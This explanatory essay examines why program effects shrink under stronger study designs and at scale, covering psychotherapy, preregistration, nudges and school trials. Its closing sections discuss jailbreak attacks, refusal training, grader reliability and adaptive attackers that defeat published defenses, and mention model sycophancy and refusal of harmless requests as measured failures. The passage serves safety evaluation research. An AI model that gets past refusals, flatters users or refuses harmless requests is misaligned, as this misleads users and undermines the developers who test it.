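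In research on psychotherapy for depression, the weak and strong studies being compared are mostly randomized trials, so randomization alone does not make a study strong. A randomized trial can still be too small, let staff foresee which group the next patient will join, leave dropouts out of the analysis, or use raters who know which patients received therapy. Cuijpers and colleagues (2010) scored trials for quality from 0 to 8. *Raising Awareness for the Replication Crisis in Clinical Psychology* reports that they found an average benefit of 0.22 standard deviations in high-quality trials and 0.74 in the rest. Each extra quality point was associated with a 0.07 smaller benefit. Only a small minority of the trials were high-quality, so the 0.22 estimate rests on much less evidence than the 0.74 estimate.

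Later work found a smaller drop. *Does the use of pharmacotherapy interact with the effects of psychotherapy?* (2023) reported an average benefit of 0.71 across all trials and 0.45 across those with a low risk of bias. That is a drop of about 37%, compared with about 70% in the 2010 paper. However, the two papers judged quality differently, and the 0.71 average includes the trials with a low risk of bias. Adjusting for publication bias gave estimates between 0.25 and 0.58, depending on the method.

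Some of the remaining shrinkage comes from the choice of control group. Many trials compare therapy with a waiting list, and others with the care that patients would usually get. *The effects of psychological treatment of perinatal depression* describes a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of studies) with 325 comparisons and an average benefit of 0.63. The benefit fell to 0.31 after the researchers excluded trials with waiting lists or some risk of bias and adjusted for publication bias. Unlike the other two steps, excluding waiting-list trials changes what therapy is compared with. Patients on a waiting list may put off seeking other help, so the true benefit of therapy can be larger compared with waiting than with usual care. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, treat waiting-list results as overestimates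 but note that the exact causes are unclear.

Some benefit remained after each of these corrections. *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression* reports 4,281 meta-analyses, one for every reasonable combination of inclusion rules and statistical methods, and most showed a small to medium effect that would matter to patients. In *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions*, an analysis of 198 trials, benefits were markedly smaller in trials with at least 50 patients per group, and larger in trials whose raters knew who had received treatment.

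Criminologists have found a similar pattern. Weisburd, Lum and Petrosino (2001), in *Does Research Design Affect Study Outcomes in Criminal Justice?*, found that weaker designs were more likely to favor the treatment and less likely to report harm. This held even when they compared randomized experiments with only strong quasi-experiments. Welsh, Peel and colleagues (2011), in *Research Design Influence on Study Outcomes in Crime and Justice*, partly replicated this work on 136 evaluations of surveillance in public places. They found a modest but statistically significant rank correlation of −0.175 between strength of design and favorable results. None of the evaluations was randomized, so this result compares only non-randomized designs with one another.

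### Preregistration and null results

A researcher who preregisters a study publicly records its main outcome before seeing the results, and so can't measure many things and then headline whichever improved. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large randomized trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

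In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome, which supports the idea that registration caused the change. If all the teams had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their original main outcome. That range is close to the earlier rate.

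The kind of outcome also changed, but this explains little of the drop. On a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list of trials, 16 of the 30 earlier ones had a main outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, compared with only 4 of the 25 later ones. The rest counted deaths or illnesses such as heart attacks. Lowering blood pressure is usually easier than preventing deaths, so the change could have produced more null results even if registration had no effect. But among trials that counted deaths or illnesses, the number that found a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. If the later trials had succeeded at the earlier rate for each kind of outcome, about 13 of the 25 would have found a benefit.

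Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Placebos were about as common in the later trials (64%) as in the earlier ones (60%), so a switch to comparing new treatments with effective drugs does not explain the fall in successes. They could not rule out that routine care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to improve outcomes. The funding institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. These changes came at about the same time as registration, and Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow a causal conclusion.

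Evidence from psychology is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) compares preregistered studies with similar non-preregistered ones. The researchers expected fewer positive results and smaller effects in the preregistered group but found neither. The preregistered studies had larger samples, which make true effects easier to detect, so additional true positives may have offset some loss of false positives. Larger samples would not explain why the effects were no smaller.

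Registered reports are stricter than preregistration, because a journal reviews the study plan and commits to publication before anyone knows the result. They tend to contain fewer positive findings than ordinary papers, according to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*. The contrast makes sense if journals do much of the selecting, because preregistration alone leaves editors free to prefer striking results.

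### Where design made little difference on average

Two large reviews suggest that weak designs do not consistently make programs look better. Lipsey and Wilson (1993), in *The Efficacy of Psychological, Educational, and Behavioral Treatment*, collected 302 meta-analyses of treatments ranging from psychotherapy to computer-aided teaching, and the average effects were overwhelmingly positive. They found only a small average difference between randomized studies and others. For example, a broad meta-analysis of psychotherapy found an average effect of 0.85 standard deviations over 475 studies, and one limited to randomized studies with good controls found 0.78 over 42. For programs that aimed to reduce juvenile delinquency, randomized studies found larger effects, averaging 0.25 over 20 studies compared with 0.17 in a broader set of 397.

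In medicine, a Cochrane review by Anglemyer and colleagues (2014) also found only a small average difference between the results of randomized trials and those of observational studies, in which researchers do not decide who gets the treatment.

These averages count against any general rule that randomization shrinks effects. They are much less reassuring about any particular study, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. LaLonde's adjusted estimates from the Panel Study were $1,246 too high for women and $2,114 too low for men. The average error is −$434 with the signs included and $1,680 without them, so the signed average makes the method look about four times as accurate as it was.

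Self-selection can bias an estimate in either direction, as the Illinois and National Supported Work results show. But hopeful raters, tests that match the lessons, outcomes chosen after the fact and unpublished failures nearly always make a program look better than it is. This difference would explain why randomization makes little difference on average in Lipsey and Wilson's collection, while study quality makes a large difference among psychotherapy trials, nearly all of which randomize. It would not explain why studies without randomization reported better results in education and criminology.

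### How much of the gap is bias

Strong and weak studies often examine different programs, and this alone can create a gap between their average results. Suppose tutoring truly raises test scores by 0.4 standard deviations and new textbooks raise them by 0.1. Tutoring is expensive, so most studies of it are small and weak, whereas a school district can easily randomize textbooks across many schools. If 80% of the weak studies and 20% of the strong ones test tutoring, the weak studies will average 0.34 and the strong ones 0.16. Better design appears to roughly halve the effect, even though every study is unbiased.

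Differences in populations, delivery and outcomes also make small and large trials hard to compare. Small trials may recruit the people most likely to benefit, or have the program's inventors deliver it with unusual care, and the benefit can shrink when ordinary staff take over. Large trials may follow people for longer or count rarer and more serious outcomes.

Reviewers try to deal with this by controlling for study features, as Cheung and Slavin did, or by comparing studies of only one type of program, as Welsh and colleagues did with surveillance. Both steps help, but the comparison is still observational, with studies in place of LaLonde's trainees. Nobody randomly assigns programs to strong or weak evaluations, and controls can remove only the differences that someone recorded.

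Double measurements like LaLonde's avoid most of this problem because the program, the participants and the outcome stay the same. Researchers have since made such comparisons using other experiments, including one on class size in Tennessee, and a later national study of job training included one in its original design. A more demanding version randomly assigns volunteers either to an experiment or to a group whose members choose their own treatment. Any difference between the two estimates that is larger than chance would produce then comes from letting people choose.

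The same idea works for flaws other than self-selection. Pupils in one trial can take both a researcher-made test and an independent one. Two raters can score the same patients, with only one knowing who received therapy. Reviewers can compare the outcome a team registered with the one it later presented as its main result. Each comparison isolates a single difference in method, which comparing separate trials can seldom do.

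Estimating one program's effect with both a randomized and a nonrandomized design gives a more certain measure of bias, but that measure is a poor correction factor for other programs. In LaLonde's study, the nonrandomized estimates erred in opposite directions for women and men in the same program, and the adjusted estimates for women differed by more than $1,000 depending on which of two national surveys supplied the comparison group.

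## What happens to effects when programs are delivered at scale

A large trial or national roll-out usually changes how the program is delivered and who takes part, as well as the study design, and the comparison group may have better alternatives than before. The true effect can therefore shrink even if the first study measured it correctly.

### Rossi's three sources of failure

Rossi believed that most findings of no effect were real, so he looked for the causes in the programs themselves: a wrong account of the problem, a wrong remedy, or poor implementation.

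He thought many prison rehabilitation programs misunderstood the problem because they treated criminality as a personality disorder. He granted that this idea had a lot of evidence behind it but thought it useless for explaining crime rates, which rise and fall without any mass change in personality. His example of a wrong remedy is an experiment that offered poor households a rent subsidy if they moved to better housing. Few moved, because the cost of moving used up most of the subsidy and many families were content with homes that failed the official standards.

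Implementation can fail because the program delivers too little. Police in Houston telephoned victims of crime to ask how they were doing and to offer help. They reached only about 230 people in a year. Most of the crimes were thefts the police had no means to solve, so they could offer little beyond referrals to other agencies. The victims they reached rated the police no better than victims who were not called.

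Rossi warned that a wrong remedy is hard to distinguish from poor implementation unless someone has delivered the program properly. Payments to released prisoners are one case where this happened. In a randomized experiment in Baltimore, researchers gave former prisoners a small income for three months, and the re-arrest rate fell by 8 percent. The US Department of Labor then ran larger experiments in Texas and Georgia, where state employment agencies made the payments. The agencies applied their usual rule for unemployment benefits and paid people only while they were out of work. The group offered payments stayed unemployed longer than the control group, and the reduction in re-arrests disappeared.

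An evaluation can also come too early. In a program called Planned Variation, leading teaching specialists tried to bring their methods into ordinary schools. Even with cooperative schools and generous funding, they needed at least a year to get workable versions running. An evaluator who measured results in that first year would have been testing methods that were barely in place.

### How much of a program people receive

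*Implementation Matters* (Durlak and DuPre, 2008) distinguishes between fidelity, which is how closely delivery follows the program's design, dosage, which is how much of the program people receive, and reach, which is the share of eligible people who take part. Suppose a drug education course has ten lessons. A teacher who follows the script exactly but stops after five lessons has high fidelity and low dosage. If only a third of the eligible pupils enroll, reach is low however well the teacher teaches.

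Durlak and DuPre reviewed programs for children and adolescents, most of them meant to prevent problems such as drug use and bullying. In 45 of 59 studies, better implementation was associated with significantly better results on at least half of the outcomes. They also drew on five meta-analyses covering 483 studies. In one meta-analysis, mentoring programs that monitored their own implementation had an average effect of 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 for programs that reported no monitoring.

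These comparisons probably overstate what better delivery would achieve. Nobody randomly assigned programs to good or poor implementation, and an organization that monitors its mentors may also have more money and better staff. Within a single program, a teacher may complete more lessons because the class is already attentive and well behaved.

One of the meta-analyses reports a much larger gain, which deserves particular caution. It covered drug prevention programs at 46 sites, where the average effect was 0.02 standard deviations. Using a regression, the analysts projected an effect of 0.24 if every site had delivered its program consistently and intensively and the comparison groups had received no other drug education. But no site was observed under all those conditions, and the analysts adjusted for factors that had shown some of the strongest links with outcomes at the same 46 sites.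 Picking predictors this way tends to exaggerate their importance.

The apparent link between delivery and outcomes also depends on how researchers measure delivery. Two of the studies gave separate results for the staff's own reports and for independent observers' ratings. The staff's reports predicted none of the three outcomes in either study, whereas the observers' ratings predicted all three in one and two in the other. A weak link may therefore only mean that staff overrated their own work.

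Perfect delivery is an unrealistic standard. Durlak and DuPre found that programs often produced benefits when implementation was around 60%, that few exceeded 80%, and that no study recorded 100% implementation by all its staff. Departures from the plan can even help. Only three of the studies measured how much staff adapted the program to local conditions, but in all three, more adaptation was associated with better results.

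### Being offered a program and receiving it

Incomplete delivery lowers the average effect of being offered a program, but not the effect on the people who take part. Economists call the first of these the intention-to-treat effect. It is measured by comparing everyone who was offered the program, including people who never turned up, with everyone who was not.

Suppose tutoring raises the reading score of any pupil who attends by 10 points. Researchers offer it to 1,000 randomly chosen pupils, while another 1,000 cannot get it and score an average of 50. If all the invited pupils attend, they average 60, and the offer has an effect of 10 points. If only half attend, the invited group averages 55:

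0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 55

The effect of offering tutoring is now 5 points, although tutoring works as well as before. Dividing 5 by the attendance rate of 0.5 gives the 10-point effect of receiving tutoring.

The lower attendance also makes the effect harder to detect. A study needs about four times as many pupils to detect a 5-point effect as reliably as a 10-point effect. A trial planned around full attendance could easily find no significant benefit.

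Comparing the pupils who attended with those who stayed away would reintroduce self-selection. Dividing the effect by the attendance rate avoids this, but it assumes that the invitation does nothing for pupils who ignore it. It also gives the effect only for the kind of pupil who accepts, and those who refuse might have gained more or less. Finally, it requires a clear distinction between receiving the program and not receiving it. If every pupil attends half the sessions, doubling the result is a guess, since the early sessions may matter more than the later ones or achieve nothing unless pupils finish the course.

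Measuring the effect of offering a program is as rigorous as measuring the effect of receiving it. A school district deciding whether to pay for tutoring needs to know the effect of offering it, because the district cannot force pupils to attend, while a researcher who wants to know whether tutoring teaches reading needs to know the effect of receiving it. The same distinction applies when a developer tests a safeguard but ships an AI product without it.

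### Early sites that respond unusually well

Effects can shrink at scale even when delivery hardly changes. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) studied a program in which the company Opower mails households a report comparing their energy use with their neighbors' and suggesting ways to save. Electric utilities tested it in 111 randomized trials with 8.6 million households.

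Allcott defines a site by its population, its treatment as actually implemented, and its economic environment, any of which can change a program's effect. The reports were much the same everywhere, so the treatment varied less than in most social programs. Savings still ranged from 0.5% of electricity use at one site to 2.6% at another, far more variation than chance would produce.

Households saved about 1.7% on average in the first ten trials and 1.26% in the next 101. Allcott tried to predict the later average from the early data, adjusting for household characteristics such as electric heating and house size. His two methods overestimated it by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, or about a third and a half. Errors of that size would overstate a national program's first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

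The traits that led some sites to adopt the program early were also linked to larger savings. Utilities in wealthier and more environmentalist areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities began with the households that used the most electricity, which had more to save, and added other customers later. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait for results from elsewhere, and their customers saved less.

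The early trials were large and randomized, and they accurately measured savings among the households in them. The error was treating those households as typical. A weaker design in more places would not have been a good substitute. Allcott found that randomized results from other sites predicted the effect at a given utility better than a non-randomized estimate from that utility's own customers did.

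Site selection can also make early results understate a program's effect. An organization keen enough to test a new program may already run several good ones, leaving the new one less to add. But there are reasons to expect early sites to be unusually favorable. Allcott describes two large trials of surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck, which admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The results were good, and use of the operation nearly doubled. A later study found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been better for some patients. AI researchers may create a similar problem if they first try a safety technique on the models where they expect it to work.

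In development economics, *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) found that the effects of the same type of intervention varied widely between studies. Vivalt's data covered 20 types of intervention and, according to *Generalisability*, a guide to trial design, included 15,024 estimates from 635 papers. Programs run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after she controlled for sample size. This fits Rossi's experience with state agencies, although governments may also run different programs or work in harder places.

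An earlier draft of Vivalt's paper, quoted in a forum post titled *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, reports that after a significant positive result, there was a 61% chance that the next study of the same intervention and outcome would find nothing significant. On average, 58% of all results were insignificant, so one success told readers very little about whether the next study would also reach significance. Those later results could have been insignificant even if the benefit persisted. If a program's effect were identical everywhere and each study had 40% power, 60% of the studies that followed a success would still be insignificant.

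### Comparison groups with better alternatives

A program can also look weaker because people outside it get better services. Durlak and DuPre note that evaluators often assume the control group receives nothing, which is almost never true in school studies. In research on psychotherapy for children, effects were about half as large when the comparison group also received some treatment.

In *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, Kline and Walters (2016) examined a large randomized study of Head Start, a US preschool program for disadvantaged children. They found that about a third of children in Head Start would otherwise have attended a competing preschool, often one that also received public money. In an earlier version of the paper, they conclude that this reduces Head Start's measured effect on test scores. They also found larger effects among children who would not otherwise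 have gone to preschool.

The effect of being offered a place in Head Start differs from the effect of attending, which can be measured against either what the child would have done otherwise or no preschool at all. Suppose any preschool raises a child's test score by 6 points over staying at home. If no other preschools exist, Head Start has an effect of 6 points on either comparison. If a third of its pupils would otherwise have gone to another preschool, its average effect compared with what they would have done falls to 4 points. If other preschools expand until two thirds of its pupils would have gone to one, that effect falls to 2 points. The effect compared with staying at home is still 6 points, because the quality of Head Start's teaching has not changed.

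The smaller figure measures how much Head Start adds to what children would learn anyway. It can understate the program's value for money, because a child who moves to Head Start from another publicly funded preschool saves public money there. When Kline and Walters counted those savings, they estimated that Head Start's benefits were well above its costs under a wide range of assumptions.

Whenever developers release a safer underlying model, an AI safety intervention has fewer failures left to prevent. Suppose a filter blocks half of all harmful answers. If a model gives harmful answers to 10% of test prompts, the filter lowers that rate by 5 percentage points. It lowers a newer model's rate of 2% by only 1 point, even though it still blocks half of the harmful answers.

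### Nudges in journals and in government

All of these changes may happen at once when governments adopt an idea from academic research. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a clearer letter or a reminder, that leaves people's options and financial incentives essentially unchanged. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges published in academic journals with nudges tested by two teams that run trials for US federal agencies and city governments. Both teams recorded every trial, whatever the result.

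| | Academic journals | Government teams |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges | 74 | 241 |
| Participants | 505,000 | 23.6 million |
| Median number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average gain in points | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Average gain relative to take-up without the nudge | 33% | 8% |

Take-up means the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged, such as getting a vaccination or paying a fine. The average gain in take-up was about six times as large in the journal trials as in the government ones when measured in percentage points, but only four times as large in relative terms. The gap was smallest when measured by the odds of taking action, which nudges raised by about 65% in the journal trials and 31% in the government ones.

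Most of the gap in points seems to come from selective publication. Among the journal papers, the best result was just above the usual threshold for significance in nine and just below it in only two. From this and similar evidence, DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers were ten times less likely to write up and publish a trial with no significant result. Without that selection, the average gain in the journals would have been 3.9 points, so selective publication accounts for (8.7 − 3.9)/(8.7 − 1.4), or 66% of the gap. In a second model, which also allowed for differences between the nudges, selective publication accounted for 77% and those differences for about 20%. DellaVigna and Linos summarize selective publication's share as about 70%.

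The 66% share is fairly uncertain because its standard error is 26 points and the evidence of selection comes from only 26 papers. The two explanations also overlap. In a simpler analysis that ignored selective publication, differences in the nudges and their settings could explain two thirds of the gap by themselves. For example, nudges involving personal contact had unusually large effects, and they made up 28% of the journal nudges but less than 1% of the government ones. But they also had small samples, so selection would have inflated their published results more than most.

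Small samples alone did little to inflate the average gain. When DellaVigna and Linos simulated the government trials with the academic trials' smaller sample sizes, the average gain stayed at 1.4 points. It rose to 3.35 points when they added selective publication.

Academic expertise doesn't seem to explain the gap. In the 24 government trials that involved university faculty, the average gain was 1.0 point, no higher than in the other government trials. Government teams reported more trouble carrying out the designs they wanted, rating how closely their trials matched their plans at 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the academics, but this difference explained little of the gap.

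The 70% figure applies to the gap between two averages, not to the share of published nudges that do not work. Selection for significance favors both lucky results and nudges that really are effective. DellaVigna and Linos could not tell how much of each kind of selection had occurred because the government teams had not repeated the published nudges exactly. The journal average was almost certainly too high, but it is not known which papers were responsible. An average gain of 1.4 points may still be a good return, since sending a better letter costs almost nothing extra.

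### Large trials in schools

*Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) covers 141 randomized trials with 1.2 million pupils, each commissioned by either a British or an American funding body. Both bodies require independent evaluators, an analysis plan registered in advance, and publication whatever the result, so selective reporting should have had little influence. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, whereas a well-known synthesis of educational research had put the typical effect at 0.40.

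Imprecision was the more serious problem for most of the individual trials. The average 95% confidence interval was 0.30 standard deviations wide, so a trial that found the average effect of 0.06 would have an interval from about −0.09 to 0.21. That range includes both slight harm and a benefit nearly as large as the reading progress American pupils make between fifth and sixth grade. Only nine of the trials had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06.

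Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also calculated a Bayes factor for each trial, which measures how much more likely the data are if the program works than if it has no effect. They called a trial uninformative if this factor was between 1/3 and 3. They found that 40% of the trials were uninformative, 38% favored no effect, and 23% favored a benefit. The evidence for a small average effect is strong, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.08, but many of the trials provide little evidence on whether the program they tested works.

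The British trials allow a rough check of whether effects are smaller under ordinary conditions. The average effect was 0.05 in trials under favorable conditions and 0.01 in trials closer to everyday practice, where the program's developers exercised less oversight. Rossi would have expected a difference in this direction. However, it was the only significant result among seven comparisons of the British trials and only just reached significance (p = 0.04), so it may be due to chance.

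Lortie-Forgues and Inglis suggest three explanations, which may all be partly true, for the small effects. The research behind the programs may have been unreliable. Designers may have turned sound research into poor programs, or schools may have delivered them badly. Or the programs may have worked, with the trials measuring outcomes too distant from what the programs changed. In one trial, schools offered pupils financial incentives to improve their motivation, and the evaluators judged the result by scores on a national examination.

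A test of motivation would probably have shown a larger effect, but it would have answered a different question, and a funder might reasonably care more about examination results. Larger samples would avoid this trade-off, but even under simple conditions, detecting an effect of 0.04 would take nearly 20,000 pupils, about eight times as many as in the median trial. Another researcher argued that much larger trials were feasible and affordable, but Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2020) doubted this in their reply, *On the practicality of extremely large educational RCTs*.

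### Testing whether the first result was wrong

A disappointing roll-out casts doubt on the original finding only to the extent that the program, the people in it and their other options stayed the same. The experiments in Texas and Georgia changed the rules for receiving payments, so they are weak evidence about how the payments worked in Baltimore.

A better test would have compared both versions in Texas by randomly dividing released prisoners into three groups, with one receiving no payments, one receiving them on Baltimore's terms and one receiving them under the employment agency's rules. If only the Baltimore version had reduced re-arrests, the agency's rules would have explained the failure in Texas, and the original finding would have gained support. If neither version had worked, the Baltimore result might have been partly luck, or Texas might have differed in its former prisoners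 or its job market. To separate these explanations, researchers would have had to repeat the original experiment in Baltimore before the city's job market changed.

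## Refusal training and jailbreak defenses under better grading and stronger attackers

Researchers who test whether an AI model will help with harmful requests can keep the model fixed and change only the grader or the attacker.

### How the defenses work and how researchers score attacks

In refusal training, developers train a model on many examples of harmful requests until it declines them and similar ones. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. To block jailbreaks and prompt injections, developers may also add warnings to the model's instructions or train it on known attacks. Some add classifiers, which are separate models that check its inputs or outputs and block any that look dangerous.

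Researchers usually judge these defenses by attack success rate. They try an attack on each of a list of harmful requests, and a grader decides which attempts succeeded. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the rate usually counts a request as a success if any of the allowed responses passes the grader. The rate depends on the grader, the number of responses allowed and the model's settings, as well as on the defense. In one of their tests, an attack that led another by 32 percentage points fell 50 points behind after they limited both to five responses and simplified the leading attack's search.

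*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity defined by a threat model. The threat model specifies what counts as success, which harmful requests attackers are likely to make, and what attackers know and what resources they have. Comparing rates from different threat models can be like comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. Even when the threat models match, a poor grader can make the comparison misleading.

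### Small test sets and inconsistent setups

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers often use just 40 or 50 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. If two defenses were tested on separate sets of 150 prompts, their attack success rates would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

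Small technical choices can matter as much. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model in several reasonable setups, varying details such as the conversation format and the model's numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A developer who tested the original model in the 85% setup and the defended model in the 71% setup could report a 14-point benefit from a defense that had no effect.

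Beyer and colleagues also compared two widely used automated graders on more than 5 million responses. The graders' success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. They recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defense, since either can produce kinds of text that are new to the grader.

They also give reasons to tolerate some of the noise from small test sets. Strong attacks can require hundreds of thousands of computations per prompt, so small test sets let university researchers try ideas they would otherwise lack the computing power to test, and 50 prompts are enough to detect a very large effect. This noise makes measured effects shrink under more rigorous evaluation mainly through selective reporting.

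### Stricter grading that makes models look safer

Many early graders searched responses for phrases such as apologies or refusals, and counted every response without them as a successful attack. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an attack with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4. They found that the model didn't refuse, but its answers were mostly too vacuous or incoherent to be helpful.

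Their grader, StrongREJECT, asks a language model three things about each response: whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A response that does not refuse but contains nothing specific or convincing scores zero, the same as a refusal.

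Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT and seven other graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, and four other graders overstated it by 0.15 to 0.35. StrongREJECT was within about 0.01 of the human average. A general content moderation tool understated harmfulness by 0.16.

The older graders gave scores that were too high partly because attacks that get past a model's refusals also tend to make its answers worse. Souly and colleagues showed this by applying 37 attacks to a model without safety training, which would have answered the harmful questions anyway. The attacks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of this model's answers the most. The same attacks tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

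Stricter grading therefore made attacks look weaker and models look safer, whereas a simple reading of Rossi's Stainless Steel Law would suggest the opposite. But a model can look safer without its defense looking more effective. Suppose an attack avoids refusal on 80% of requests without a defense and 20% with it, and half of the answers are useless in both cases. A stricter grader would report success rates of 40% and 10%. The defense's benefit falls from 60 percentage points to 30, while the relative reduction stays at 75%.

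For some defenses, better grading should increase even the relative reduction in attack success. Circuit Breakers trains a model to produce nonsense when it encounters unsafe content. A grader that checks only for refusals would count that nonsense as a successful attack. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which an automated grader wrongly flagged more answers from models with this defense than from ordinary models, which made the defense look weaker than it was.

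### Graders that err in both directions

Later studies show that the choice of grader can still decide the result. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three fairly small models with 50 harmful requests. One attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when they graded responses by searching for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when a language model applied the StrongREJECT criteria. On one model, 31 of 50 selected responses merely restated the request. For another attack, a trained classifier counted no successes, while the StrongREJECT criteria, which sound stricter, gave 37.3%. They had no human labels for these responses, so the disagreement alone does not show which grader was right.

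Some automated graders miss most harmful responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated graders with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful responses, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. Under the earlier formula for yes-or-no grading, a grader that catches 6% of harmful responses would make a true 30-point benefit look like less than 2 points.

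The same paper found that adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful answer reversed the chat-model graders' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. This makes the earlier hypothetical case, in which training changed only a model's phrasing, more plausible.

Even StrongREJECT produces many false alarms when an attack generates a large number of responses. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 responses that an automated version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. They agreed with only 1,437 of the flags (about 22%), even though they counted willing but factually wrong answers as harmful. Four other graders performed close to chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

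These figures exaggerate how often graders err in ordinary use, because the sample left out responses that StrongREJECT rated safe, including plain refusals, which almost any grader recognizes. They are more informative about attacks that try thousands of variations and stop at the first one flagged. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, an attack that generates 10,000 harmless responses will produce about ten false successes. The paper corrects for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after correction.

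StrongREJECT nonetheless compares fairly well with other jailbreak evaluators. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) finds that it performed consistently well on two datasets, and attributes this partly to its separate ratings for refusal and answer quality.

### Question format and agent scaffolds

An agent scaffold is software that controls how a model works through a task, for example by making it reason in steps or by dividing the work among several copies. Developers usually test models without scaffolds and then sell products that use scaffolds. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is a preregistered study of whether models' safety scores stay the same when a scaffold is added. It covered six models and 62,808 responses on tests of social bias, truthfulness, refusal of harmless requests and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes),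 but it did not test jailbreaks.

Without a scaffold, 72.8% of responses were safe. A scaffold that added step-by-step reasoning lowered this by 0.7 points, and one that added a critic lowered it by 0.6. Both results were equivalent to no change, within a 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance. A third scaffold, which split each question into parts for separate copies of the model, lowered the safety rate by 7.3 points.

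The large drop was mostly a measurement artifact. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, and the scaffold almost always left out the answer options when it split up a question. The copies therefore answered without seeing the choices, but the scoring still required one of them. A version of the scaffold that kept the options recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss.

Gringras then gave five models the same 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

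| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Avoiding social bias | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Changing the format moved the safety scores by roughly 5 to 20 points, while changing the scaffold within a single format typically moved them by less than 2. Open-ended grading is unlikely to have just been more lenient, since that should have raised the scores on the two controls too. On the bias test, the open-ended format let models say that a passage did not contain enough information, an answer they often failed to choose from a list.

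The open-ended format is more realistic, since most people ask chatbots open questions, and it made the models look safer. It would also have made some interventions look weaker. On the bias test, the best and worst models were 8.4 points apart in multiple-choice form but only about 2.5 points apart in open-ended form. Training that moved a model from the bottom of this group to the top would have shown less than a third as much improvement in open-ended form, because there were almost no failures left to prevent.

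The effects also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. The scaffold that split up questions made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic by 16.8 points and Llama 4 less sycophantic by 18.8. In a forum post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras adds that three of his five directional predictions failed. He also found that grading refusals by keywords would have created or reversed five of his findings. He built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, but his main conclusions held when he left that model out.

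### Attackers who adapt to the defense

Better grading and more realistic questions have made refusal training and jailbreak defenses look stronger in some cases and weaker in others, while stronger attackers have mostly made them look weaker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Those evaluations had used fixed lists of old attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defense.

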